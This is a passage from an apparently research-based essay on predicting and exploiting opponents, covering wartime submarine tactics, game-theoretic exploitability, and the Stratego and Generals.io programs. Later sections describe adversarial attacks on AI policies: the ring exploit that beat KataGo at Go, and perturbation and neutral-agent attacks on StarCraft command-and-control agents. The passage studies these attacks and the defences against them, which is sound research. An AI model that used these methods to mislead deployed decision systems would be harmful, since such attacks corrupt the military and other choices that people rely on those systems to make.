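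Captain Gilbert Roberts headed the unit, and much of his staff came from the Women's Royal Naval Service. *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) describes how they used the floor as a giant board to approximate an attack on a convoy. According to Sky History, the games revealed how U-boats attacked and then disappeared, and the team replayed them to find a countermeasure. They developed Raspberry, a coordinated sweep by the escorts to find the hidden U-boat. Sky History credits the unit's tactics for the unprecedented number of U-boats the Allies were sinking by mid-1942.

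Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, disputes much of this. The two main books about the unit draw heavily on memoirs that Roberts wrote more than twenty years later, in poor health. In the memoirs, Roberts reasons that U-boats fired from inside the convoy's lanes and then submerged. Carlson checked this against German documents and U-boat commanders' biographies and concluded that Roberts was wrong. He also argues that Raspberry was largely a revision of Buttercup, a manoeuvre by Commander Frederic Walker, an anti-submarine specialist. Both aimed to catch a U-boat after a night attack. Raspberry began with a sonar search and covered the convoy's whole perimeter, while Buttercup covered one side.

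Carlson's conference slides give more detail on these conclusions than on the evidence for them. By his dates, Roberts's superior heard about Raspberry in early April 1942, escorts seem to have first used it in May, and the navy cancelled it in May 1943. Raspberry therefore had little time to transform the campaign by the middle of 1942. Allied navies could also reach the convoy routes more easily after two new bases in Northern Ireland came into operation in February 1942, according to Sloan (2019) in *The Royal Navy and Organizational Learning*. Crediting Raspberry with extra sinkings would require comparing convoys that used it with similar convoys that did not, and no such comparison seems to exist. However, *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, a 2025 history of U-boat tactics, calls the unit's tactics "highly effective".

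The unit's games are weak evidence because an umpire had to decide what happened in them, and even an honest umpire can only test a tactic against the enemy he imagines. In one well-known story, Admiral Sir Max Horton played the submarine against Janet Okell, a junior member of the staff, and lost five times in a row. Carlson notes that Horton's biographer tells it differently, and accuses Roberts of skewing the results as umpire.

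A countermeasure can also work when the model behind it is wrong. In September 1943, U-boats began firing torpedoes that homed in on propeller noise. Within about eight days, the British command had sent out a draft of Step Aside, a manoeuvre in which an escort turned away from the torpedo's likely path and then slowed down. Roberts claimed that his unit devised it, but Carlson credits civilian engineers. The British believed that the torpedo detected sound through a single forward beam, but it had two, angled to either side. Carlson thinks that Step Aside worked mainly because a slower propeller made less noise. Even so, these torpedoes had hit nearly two dozen escorts by the end of the war.

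The unit's effect on training is better documented. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between March 1942 and July 1945. Most escort commanders were reservists or foreign officers with no formal education in hunting submarines. Although Carlson criticises the unit, he calls it an extremely effective trainer.

### How much the commander matters

Launders's skill only partly explains *Venturer*'s success. His record was good but uneven. On the command course he hit with 14 of 24 practice attacks, but his instructor marked a couple of the hits "very lucky" and also criticised him for missing the target's last zig. Going by *Venturer*'s patrol reports, five of his ten torpedo attacks before U-864 sank a ship, and Hezlet credits him with one more. Equipment mattered as well. In January 1945 the Norwegian submarine *Utsira* fired four torpedoes at a U-boat from only 800 yards, but they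 exploded too early and the U-boat escaped.

A better test would keep the boat and crew the same and change the captain. USS *Seahorse* came close to that in 1943. *Confidence in His Team* (Holwitt, 2019) describes how its first captain, Donald McGregor, refused to attack ships whose escorts might have sonar. His second in command, Slade Cutter, kept urging him to attack until McGregor confined him to his cabin. The first patrol was disappointing, though Holwitt gives no count. Two senior officers then replaced McGregor with Cutter, who sank five ships on his next patrol and 19 over four patrols.

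Almost all the crew stayed, with only one sailor accepting the offer of a transfer. This is strong evidence that one captain's decisions had held *Seahorse* back, because a boat cannot sink anything if its captain refuses to attack. It is weaker evidence of Cutter's tactical skill, since he brought in Ralph Pleatman, an expert with the torpedo computer, and let the senior enlisted man, Joseph McGrievy, who had remarkable night vision, direct the boat in night attacks. The crew also had a patrol's experience by then. An officer of USS *Trigger* recalls in American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence* (2025) that his boat started slowly and improved steadily as its crew learned. And when a navy replaces a captain after an unusually bad patrol, the next patrol will tend to be better whoever is in command.

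Both men's decisions depended on how they saw the enemy. McGregor was convinced that Japanese escorts would find and sink him. Cutter's successes eventually made him so dismissive of the escorts that Captain John Brown, who oversaw training, took him off the boat. Cutter said later that he might not have come back from a fifth patrol. A captain whose model of the opponent has worked for four patrols can become more confident than the evidence warrants.

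Lists of the most successful captains exaggerate differences in skill, because chance would produce some high scorers even among equals. If 400 equally good captains each sank three ships on average, with every sinking independent of the others, about five would sink eight or more and about twenty would sink none. A total of nineteen, like Cutter's, would be almost impossible, so luck of this simple kind cannot explain it. But sinkings are not independent. *Seahorse* destroyed one convoy in an 82-hour running battle, and a captain who never met a convoy had no such opportunity. A fair comparison would have to count the targets each captain encountered as well as the ships each one sank.

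It would also have to include captains who were lost. Samuel Dealey, another very successful captain, died with the crew of USS *Harder* on his sixth patrol in command. His former second in command had seen him become "quite casual" about Japanese defences. If bold captains sink more ships and also die more often, studying only the survivors will make boldness look safer than it was. Removing unsuccessful captains also distorts the record, because some of them might have improved. Dudley Morton lost command of USS *Dolphin* for poor performance, but Brown gave him a second chance, and in USS *Wahoo* he became one of the three highest-scoring US submarine captains of the war.

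So individual commanders did matter, most clearly in whether they attacked at all. There is much weaker evidence that some were unusually good at predicting a particular opponent, and *Venturer*'s single attack is not enough to show that they were.

### Modelling an opponent with little data

A computer could do the zigzag calculation instantly but would have more trouble getting the data. Launders had a few glimpses of a periscope and a plot full of errors, and he faced that opponent only once. A method that needs hundreds of examples of the same captain's behaviour would have had almost nothing to learn from. To be useful that morning, a machine would have needed what Launders already knew, such as the route into the fjord, the effect of the tide and some idea of how a U-boat with engine trouble gets home. It could learn much of that from other boats, provided this captain behaved like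 the others.

Predicting Wolfram's moves from his habits would also have depended on his remaining unaware of it. An opponent who suspects that someone is predicting his moves can abandon the habit or keep it up as bait, and the predictor cannot tell which he has chosen from the observations collected so far.

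## Stratego and Generals.io: machines that beat the best players without studying them

A player who can't tell whether an opponent's pattern is a habit or bait can choose not to predict that opponent at all. Some games have a strategy that at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Programs that aim for such a strategy have beaten the best human players of Stratego and Generals.io, two war games with hidden forces, without keeping any record of how those people play.

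### A habit in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. A player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability scores 0 on average against anyone, because any move the opponent makes wins, loses and draws equally often. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average.

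A strategy's exploitability is how much it would lose, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every game.

Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, equilibrium play still earns 0. Always playing paper beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a quarter, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. Departing from equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's habits is called exploitation. If the habit was bait and the opponent switches to scissors, paper loses 1 a game, and one such loss cancels the average gain from four games. The player must be 80 per cent sure that the habit is real to break even, since 0.8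 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1.

A cautious player can mix the two strategies. Playing paper in a random third of the games and equal thirds in the rest cuts both the gain and the possible loss to a third. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling, who worked on poker programs, published a method that finds better compromises, called restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the predicted habit with probability w and otherwise does whatever hurts most. It then chooses the strategy with the highest value of

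w × (average gain against the habit) − (1 − w) × (largest average loss).

| Strategy | Average result against the habit | Average result in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in a third of games, equal thirds in the rest | +0.083 | −0.333 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, never scissors | +0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The third strategy earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk. It drops scissors, which does badly against someone who favours rock, but keeps some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. In this example the method recommends equal thirds when w is below 2/3, the third strategy when w is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always playing paper when w is above 8/9. At 80 per cent, always playing paper breaks even, while the third strategy earns 0.067 a game. These thresholds depend on the stakes, and a captain who could lose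 the boat would need to be much surer.

Safe exploitation is stricter, because it never lets the player's expected total fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2012 that a player who gambles only with past winnings can still break this rule. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability in the first game and then, only after a win, plays paper in the second. An opponent who knows this will answer with scissors. The player's total then averages 0 after winning or drawing the first game and −1 after losing it, so the expected total is −1/3, below the guaranteed 0. This happens because the first win came from luck rather than a mistake by the opponent.

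A player can safely risk as much as the opponent's real mistakes are worth. A real mistake is a move that loses on average even to equilibrium play. Rock-paper-scissors has none. If it had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent who chose that move a tenth of the time would give an equilibrium player an average of 0.1 points a game, even if that player never noticed the habit. Complicated games have many such mistakes, so a program can win heavily at them without studying anyone.

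### Poker programs and DeepNash

Poker programs were the first to beat leading professionals at a major game of hidden information. Libratus beat four of them in 2017, and Pluribus later beat professionals at six-player tables, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Libratus did use data from its opponents. Overnight, it filled gaps in its own strategy by working out better replies to bets the professionals had made, but it didn't build a profile of any one player.

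The methods behind these programs need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A Texas hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, while Stratego pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn the identity of both pieces, and at least one piece leaves the board. A player can therefore attack to get information, but doing so also gives information away, as using active sonar does.

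DeepMind's program DeepNash learned through self-play to approach equilibrium play, and in 2022 it showed that a machine could compete with experts at Stratego. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which DeepNash gave up two strong pieces early but located five of its opponent's strongest. Although behind in material, it estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent, and it won. A policy trained to win had learned to give up pieces for information, much as the submarine officers in Project Nemo devoted most of their effort to finding things out.

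DeepNash won 84 per cent of its counted games on the Gravon website and reached the site's all-time top three. Sokota and colleagues give two reasons to discount that ranking. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of its highest-ranked opponents.

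### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Ataraxos, a program that Sokota and colleagues introduced in November 2025, has the same aim as DeepNash but also explicitly estimates the hidden pieces and searches before each move.

One of its networks arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from games the system plays against itself. Simple self-play can cycle through strategies in a game like this. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training would push a policy that favours rock towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. To reduce this cycling, the designers rewarded variety in the arrangements and penalised the moving network for straying too far from random play. They made these rewards and penalties strong early in training, when each update was large, and weakened them as the updates became smaller. When they weakened them too fast, the policy improved quickly at first,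 then lost its variety and with it much of its capacity to learn. It also often became easy to exploit.

This training took 163 million games and one week on 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The designers then spent four days on four H100s training a belief network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from self-play, where the computer has recorded the true pieces and can correct every estimate. All of this cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

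During a game, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate many possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, with more likely arrangements appearing more often. It tries each candidate move on these arrangements and plays the game forward for up to 40 moves, using its own policy for both sides. It then averages the estimated results, makes the better moves more probable, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities. Against its human opponent, the search used 1,000 simulated continuations and took about 1.26 seconds a move.

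Always taking the highest-scoring move can make a player easy to exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game. The first player earns 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ, and the second player tries to keep those earnings low. In equilibrium, both choose heads two-thirds of the time. Suppose the first player's search assumes that the second player does this. Heads and tails then both earn 2/3 on average, so the search could choose heads every time. But a second player who notices will always choose tails and leave the first with nothing. The search estimated the opponent's strategy correctly, but its own strategy was badly exploitable because it treated the opponent's behaviour as fixed.

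One remedy is to let the simulated opponent revise its earlier choices during the search. In theory this guarantees a strategy no more exploitable than the one the search started from. Ataraxos uses a simpler safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the trained policy. According to Kubicek and colleagues, the penalty limits the possible damage, but the search can still make the strategy more exploitable in the worst case.

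Sokota and colleagues measured the safeguard's effect using Elo ratings, which express playing strength as a number. The policy rated 2095 without search and 2218 with the normal search. When they removed the penalty that kept the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1733, lower than with no search at all. The unrestrained search had fitted its moves to quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1733 would score about 6 per cent against one rated 2218, although the researchers warn that Elo is a rough measure for Stratego.

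### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85 per cent if each draw counts as half a win. Sokota and colleagues say that no one has achieved such a margin at the highest level of human play, where even the best players have to take risks that sometimes fail.

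Niemeijer had one important advantage. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and the games were spread over three weeks, so he had time to look for a weakness and return to it. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered these conditions a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

A longer test used Barrage Stratego, a faster form of the game with eight pieces a side. Niemeijer first played 50 games against the policy without search, which won 26, lost 21 and drew 3. He then played 50 against the policy with search, which won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. By then he had learned a good deal about how the program set up its pieces, which it did the same way with or without search. Because search was added for the second match, the results don't show how much this knowledge helped him, but it didn't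 fully offset the benefit of search.

Players who studied the games noticed that the program's pieces were hard to identify from their movements. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, and it used others that people consider far too risky. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the program's designers, as saying that a person may become alarmed when a valuable piece is exposed, whereas the program neither overcorrects nor gives away its secrets. The program gains this advantage from its own behaviour and doesn't need any knowledge of the opponent.

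In twenty games, an excellent player with three weeks to prepare did not find a dependable weakness in Ataraxos, but that does not prove the program is unbeatable. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly only in games far smaller than Stratego. A policy trained solely to beat Ataraxos would be a harsher test, and a test of this kind has exposed a weakness in a Go program.

### Generals.io

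Generals.io is an online game in which each player starts from one cell of a grid, the general, and tries to capture the opponent's general. Players see only the cells they own and those next to them. They move simultaneously, once every half second, and a public scoreboard shows the total size of each side's land and army but not their locations. A player can feint at one side of the map while a larger force goes around the other side unseen.

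In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play the two-player version. Its input includes 38 maps showing terrain, visible armies, recent changes, and where and how long ago it last saw enemy forces. It also receives the opponent's army and land totals for the last 512 turns. If the opponent's land suddenly stops growing, for example, the opponent may be gathering troops for an attack. The designers chose what the agent would remember, and the agent learned how to use that information.

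The agent trained for seven days on four processors, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never reaches a distant general, so it would rarely have received a reward to learn from. The researchers therefore started with the generals between two and six steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

For two months from April 2026, the agent played on the game's public ladder, which matches players and ranks them. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and led all ten weekly standings. Against the two highest-rated humans, counting games until 20 September, it won 189 and lost 67 to Mithraaaa, and won 32 and lost 18 to shimatetsu. There is little doubt that the agent was stronger than Mithraaaa, but the evidence is weaker for shimatetsu, because 32 wins in 50 games is consistent with a true win rate only slightly above half.

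Some of the agent's advantage may come from speed. It chose a move in about 32 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, so the half-second turns put it under no time pressure. The ladder results don't distinguish the effect of speed from that of better judgement about what was hidden in the fog.

Straka and colleagues report how often the agent lost but not why. It lost 30 per cent of its games against people rated 100 or more, and 12 per cent against those rated below 80. These losses don't point to a particular weakness, because even perfect equilibrium play would win only half its games against an equally perfect opponent, and stronger players make fewer mistakes to profit from. A player who won more and more often over many games would be more worrying, but there is no obvious sign of one. Mithraaaa lost 184 games and won 65 during the two months, then lost 5 and won 2 afterwards. Shimatetsu's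 record went from 25 losses and 17 wins to 7 losses and 1 win. The later games are too few to be conclusive, and these totals could hide a trick that worked for a while.

Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, writes that self-play in the first version of the project always produced an extremely aggressive agent. It reached the top 100, but people who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it. Straka first addressed this by also rewarding gains in land, army and castles, and by training the agent against a small pool of its earlier versions. With these changes, it reached the top 25. The later agent needed neither change, because a much faster simulator gave it far more practice. Straka and colleagues then published that agent and its simulator, and other people began building on them. By the time Straka wrote his account,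 the agent had slipped to second on the ladder, as can happen when a policy stops learning and its rivals improve.

### Hidden pieces and personal habits

Neither program models individual opponents. Ataraxos played the same strategy throughout its match with Niemeijer. The Generals.io agent's memory resets to zero after every game, so it began its 256th game against Mithraaaa with no more information about that player than it had at the start of the first.

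Within a game, however, both programs infer a great deal about what the opponent has hidden. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and examined one component of their agent's network whose activity seemed to follow the opponent's hidden general. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the general, the component's activity peaked on the correct patch 32 per cent of the time and within one patch of it 79 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 1.6 and 12 per cent of the time. The network therefore held information about the general's location, but this doesn't show that the information affected its moves.

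Inferring a hidden fact is different from learning a person's habits, but it still requires some assumption about behaviour. In one game, DeepNash used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase a strong one. Its opponent decided that the pursuer must be the Marshal, the strongest piece, and lost a Spy trying to ambush it. The odds work as they did for the zigzag that *Venturer* followed. If the pursuer is equally likely at first to be the Marshal or a Scout, and players chase with the Marshal nine times as often as with a Scout, then the chase makes the probability of a Marshal 90 per cent. If a player chases equally often with either, the chase provides no information. The 90 per cent figure may therefore be roughly right for Stratego players in general but badly wrong for a particular player.

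Ataraxos handles this by assuming that its opponent plays much as it does. Sokota and colleagues also tested a version that drew its inferences as if the opponent moved at random. Its rating was 2148, 70 points below the normal version, although the margins of error overlap. Reading the opponent's moves more realistically therefore probably helped, but much less than keeping the search under control.

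Other systems do try to learn how a particular opponent behaves. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) describes three approaches. The simplest counts how often the opponent has chosen each action. Another starts with several possible types of opponent and updates the probability of each, as a captain might when deciding whether a U-boat zigzags regularly. The third assumes that opponents are predicting the program's moves, and reasons one step further than they do. For air combat, the paper proposes estimating an enemy pilot's appetite for risk from how he manoeuvred in earlier engagements. Pilots who review recorded engagements may have such data, but a submarine commander who meets an opponent for the first time doesn't.

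With enough data, people are quite predictable. In 2020 Lei Wang and colleagues tested a rock-paper-scissors program that combined several simple predictors, each based on a different number of previous moves. For each move, the program used the predictor that had done best over a short run of recent rounds, such as the last five or ten. It beat more than 95 per cent of 52 people, who each played 300 rounds. Anyone choosing at random would have had an even chance. But a win over 300 rounds can be narrow, and these volunteers were not trained to deceive.

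Chess players have individual styles that a machine can learn. In 2021 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built a system that could pick out one player from thousands with 98 per cent accuracy, given 100 of that player's games. A later system, Maia4All, reduced the number of games needed to model one person's moves from about 5,000 to 20 by starting from what it had learned about other players, much as Launders could start from what U-boats usually did. Recognising a player or predicting their moves is not the same as beating them, and chess players usually have no reason to disguise their style.

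Ataraxos would have gained little from modelling Niemeijer. It had already scored 85 per cent against him, and departing from its strategy to win a few more points would have given him something to exploit. Modelling an opponent helps more when no good equilibrium strategy is available, or when equilibrium play gains nothing from the opponent's habits, such as playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors. A submarine commander may well face both conditions, but usually won't have 20 games against the same opponent to learn from.

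### Why war is harder to practise

Both programs depended on simulators that reproduced the real game exactly. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games of Generals.io in their simulator, which matched the original on every cell for all 3.9 million turns. It could also run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor, so the agent could practise on a very large number of games. Sokota and colleagues think their method is now practical for many decisions that people can simulate quickly and accurately.

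A naval simulator could run fast, but nobody could check it against a war that hasn't happened. Its designers would have to estimate how sound travels on a given day, how quiet the enemy boat is and what its weapons can do. In 1943 the British misunderstood how the new German acoustic torpedo detected its target, and a policy trained in a simulator would learn any such mistake built into it. An attack in Stratego also always reveals what the piece was, while a sonar team can track a contact for hours and still not be sure what it is.

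Farina thinks such systems are still far from being used for real decisions. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* quotes him as saying that a person must have the final say on whether to follow a recommendation, and must first be able to assess the basis for it.

The games also come with an agreed score. A player wins by capturing the flag or the general, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. A submarine captain may have to weigh sinking an enemy against losing the boat, revealing that a submarine is in the area or widening a war. Someone would have to assign numbers to these outcomes before training could begin, and experienced officers might disagree about the numbers. The opponent's losses may not equal the captain's gains, since both sides may want to avoid a wider war. Equilibrium play then loses its guarantee, because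 an opponent might accept a loss to inflict one.

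## Go: a superhuman program beaten by a trained adversary

Pim Niemeijer had twenty games and three weeks to find a weakness in Ataraxos, but a machine can play a million games looking for one. Researchers train an adversarial policy solely to beat one particular machine player. In 2022 a team trained one against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary won nearly every game, even though novices could beat it.

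### Training against a frozen copy

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the strongest version they attacked played like a weak professional without search and became superhuman when it searched more than about 128 positions a move.

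The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was that the researchers could run a copy of KataGo as often as they liked and see its network's output for any position, although the attack didn't use the numbers inside the network. The copy was also frozen, so it never learned from its defeats.

The adversary began with random play and was rewarded in training for winning, regardless of the margin. When Ataraxos looked ahead, it assumed that its opponent played much as it did, but the adversary predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network. Launders could never have had such a direct model of the captain of U-864.

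Even this model was imperfect, because it usually left out KataGo's search, which would have taken too much compute to simulate at every step. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary had lost and found that it had missed a chance to win in four. In some of these, it had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. A version that also simulated KataGo's search found the right move.

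As with the Generals.io agent, the researchers made the task easy at first, starting the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it to stronger versions as it improved, then gave the strongest version more and more search. Training took about a million games, less than 2 per cent of the number KataGo had learned from, and 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

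Their first adversary used a simpler trick to win. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and two passes in a row end a game of Go. This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test. But another adversary, which they trained against the corrected program, exposed a much more serious weakness.

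### The ring

Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, so a large part of the skill in Go is judging which groups are safe.

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between enemy stones on both sides. KataGo can usually save the ring, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. It then loses the game because it loses so many stones at once.

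In one game that the Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90 per cent before the tenth move. The adversary started the small group at move 20, began to encircle the ring at move 74 and closed the trap at move 189. Until then, someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move that saved the ring. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent almost to the end and often collapses just one move before the capture, too late to be a useful warning to anyone relying on it.

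David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that form a ring, which are very rare in normal games. A program trained by self-play practises only on positions that its own style of play produces. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, enough to break the ring but barely affect the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

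The adversary loses to players who see the trap. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. A single rating of playing strength cannot represent this rock-paper-scissors cycle.

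### More search, other programs and a human attacker

Giving KataGo more time to search helped, but not enough.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour a move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search a billion positions from each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

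If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, KataGo averaged −0.946 a game at 4,096 positions. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.946, close to the value of 1 for a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

The adversary did much worse against two other superhuman programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins are remarkable for such a weak player, since the best humans almost never beat either program. The adversary also had the wrong model of these opponents, because it predicted their moves with KataGo's network.

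A person could apply the method to other programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then used its method without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs, although the adversary had learned it by playing against only one.

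### Three defences

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough to win all 50 games against the original adversary while searching only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against a version that searched 4,096 positions a move.

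Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One adversary used another ring and won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. A second adversary won 91 per cent at 512 positions with a new attack. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Wu added both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the first adversary's win rate fell to 3 per cent and the second lost all 200 games. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made a larger ring and won 75 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 positions.

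They then tried to find and fix KataGo's weaknesses in advance, with nine rounds of training. In each, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries, but one that was trained further against it won 59 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Two others, which never had access to the intermediate versions, won 81 and 91 per cent at 512 positions but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. The defence therefore gave some protection against an attacker who had seen only the finished program. The defended KataGo was also somewhat weaker than the original, which won 66 per cent of the games between them.

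The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board starting from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program was roughly as strong as top professionals and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 positions, and a newly trained adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 positions.

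The defences are easier to compare when every defended program searches 65,536 positions a move. The last column compares the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier training it built on, with the computing used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions (December 2023 network) | 27% | 13% |
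| Constructed positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer had relatively little training, while its adversary had already trained at length against KataGo. The adversary's extra training against the transformer took less computing than training the transformer did.

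*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to ring positions. Finding attacks also takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that finds situations a policy handles badly and doesn't require training an adversary. Such a method might make it practical to defend against many more attacks.

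It is less clear how vulnerable KataGo is today. In May 2024, the project began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. Earlier results give little reason to assume that greater strength removed the problem, since every network they tested was superhuman or close to it.

### Attacks on command and control policies

Researchers have also attacked policies that direct simulated troops. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, used two military scenarios that the US Army Research Laboratory had built in the strategy game StarCraft II. The policy's forces attacked across a dry riverbed in one scenario and defended a base in the other. The policy received a picture of the map and a list of facts about the units, then directed each type of unit to do nothing or to attack towards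 one of nine areas.

The attacker in this study intercepted the policy's information and altered it slightly, rather than playing against it. The changes were meant to go unnoticed by a person checking the map. In most cases, even very small changes caused a steep fall in the policy's median score. In the riverbed scenario, the policy sent troops to areas with no enemy in them. Its aircraft, which were crucial to winning, finished with an average of 2 per cent of their health, while the enemy's aircraft kept 77 per cent. In the other scenario, the troops retreated when they would normally have pursued the enemy.

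Attacks barely affected one policy, but that policy had scored much lower than the others even before any attack. Small changes to its input rarely changed its choices. Dabholkar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they stopped training a better policy early. A policy that responds little to what it observes is harder to mislead, but it also misses real changes in the battle, so resistance to attack is not enough reason to choose a policy.

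This attacker knew everything about the network and could tamper with its data. At sea, such tampering would mean breaking into the boat's computers. An enemy submarine can more easily put misleading sounds in the water. That is closer to the Go attack, in which the adversary changed KataGo's input only by making legal moves.

An attacker may not need to fight its victim. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added apparently neutral units to StarCraft II battles and trained them to disrupt one side without engaging it. They report that this cut the victims' win rate by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps. A rough equivalent at sea would be a merchant ship whose movements mislead a submarine's software. But the training was again very long, taking about two million simulated battles on one map.

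### What an enemy at sea would need

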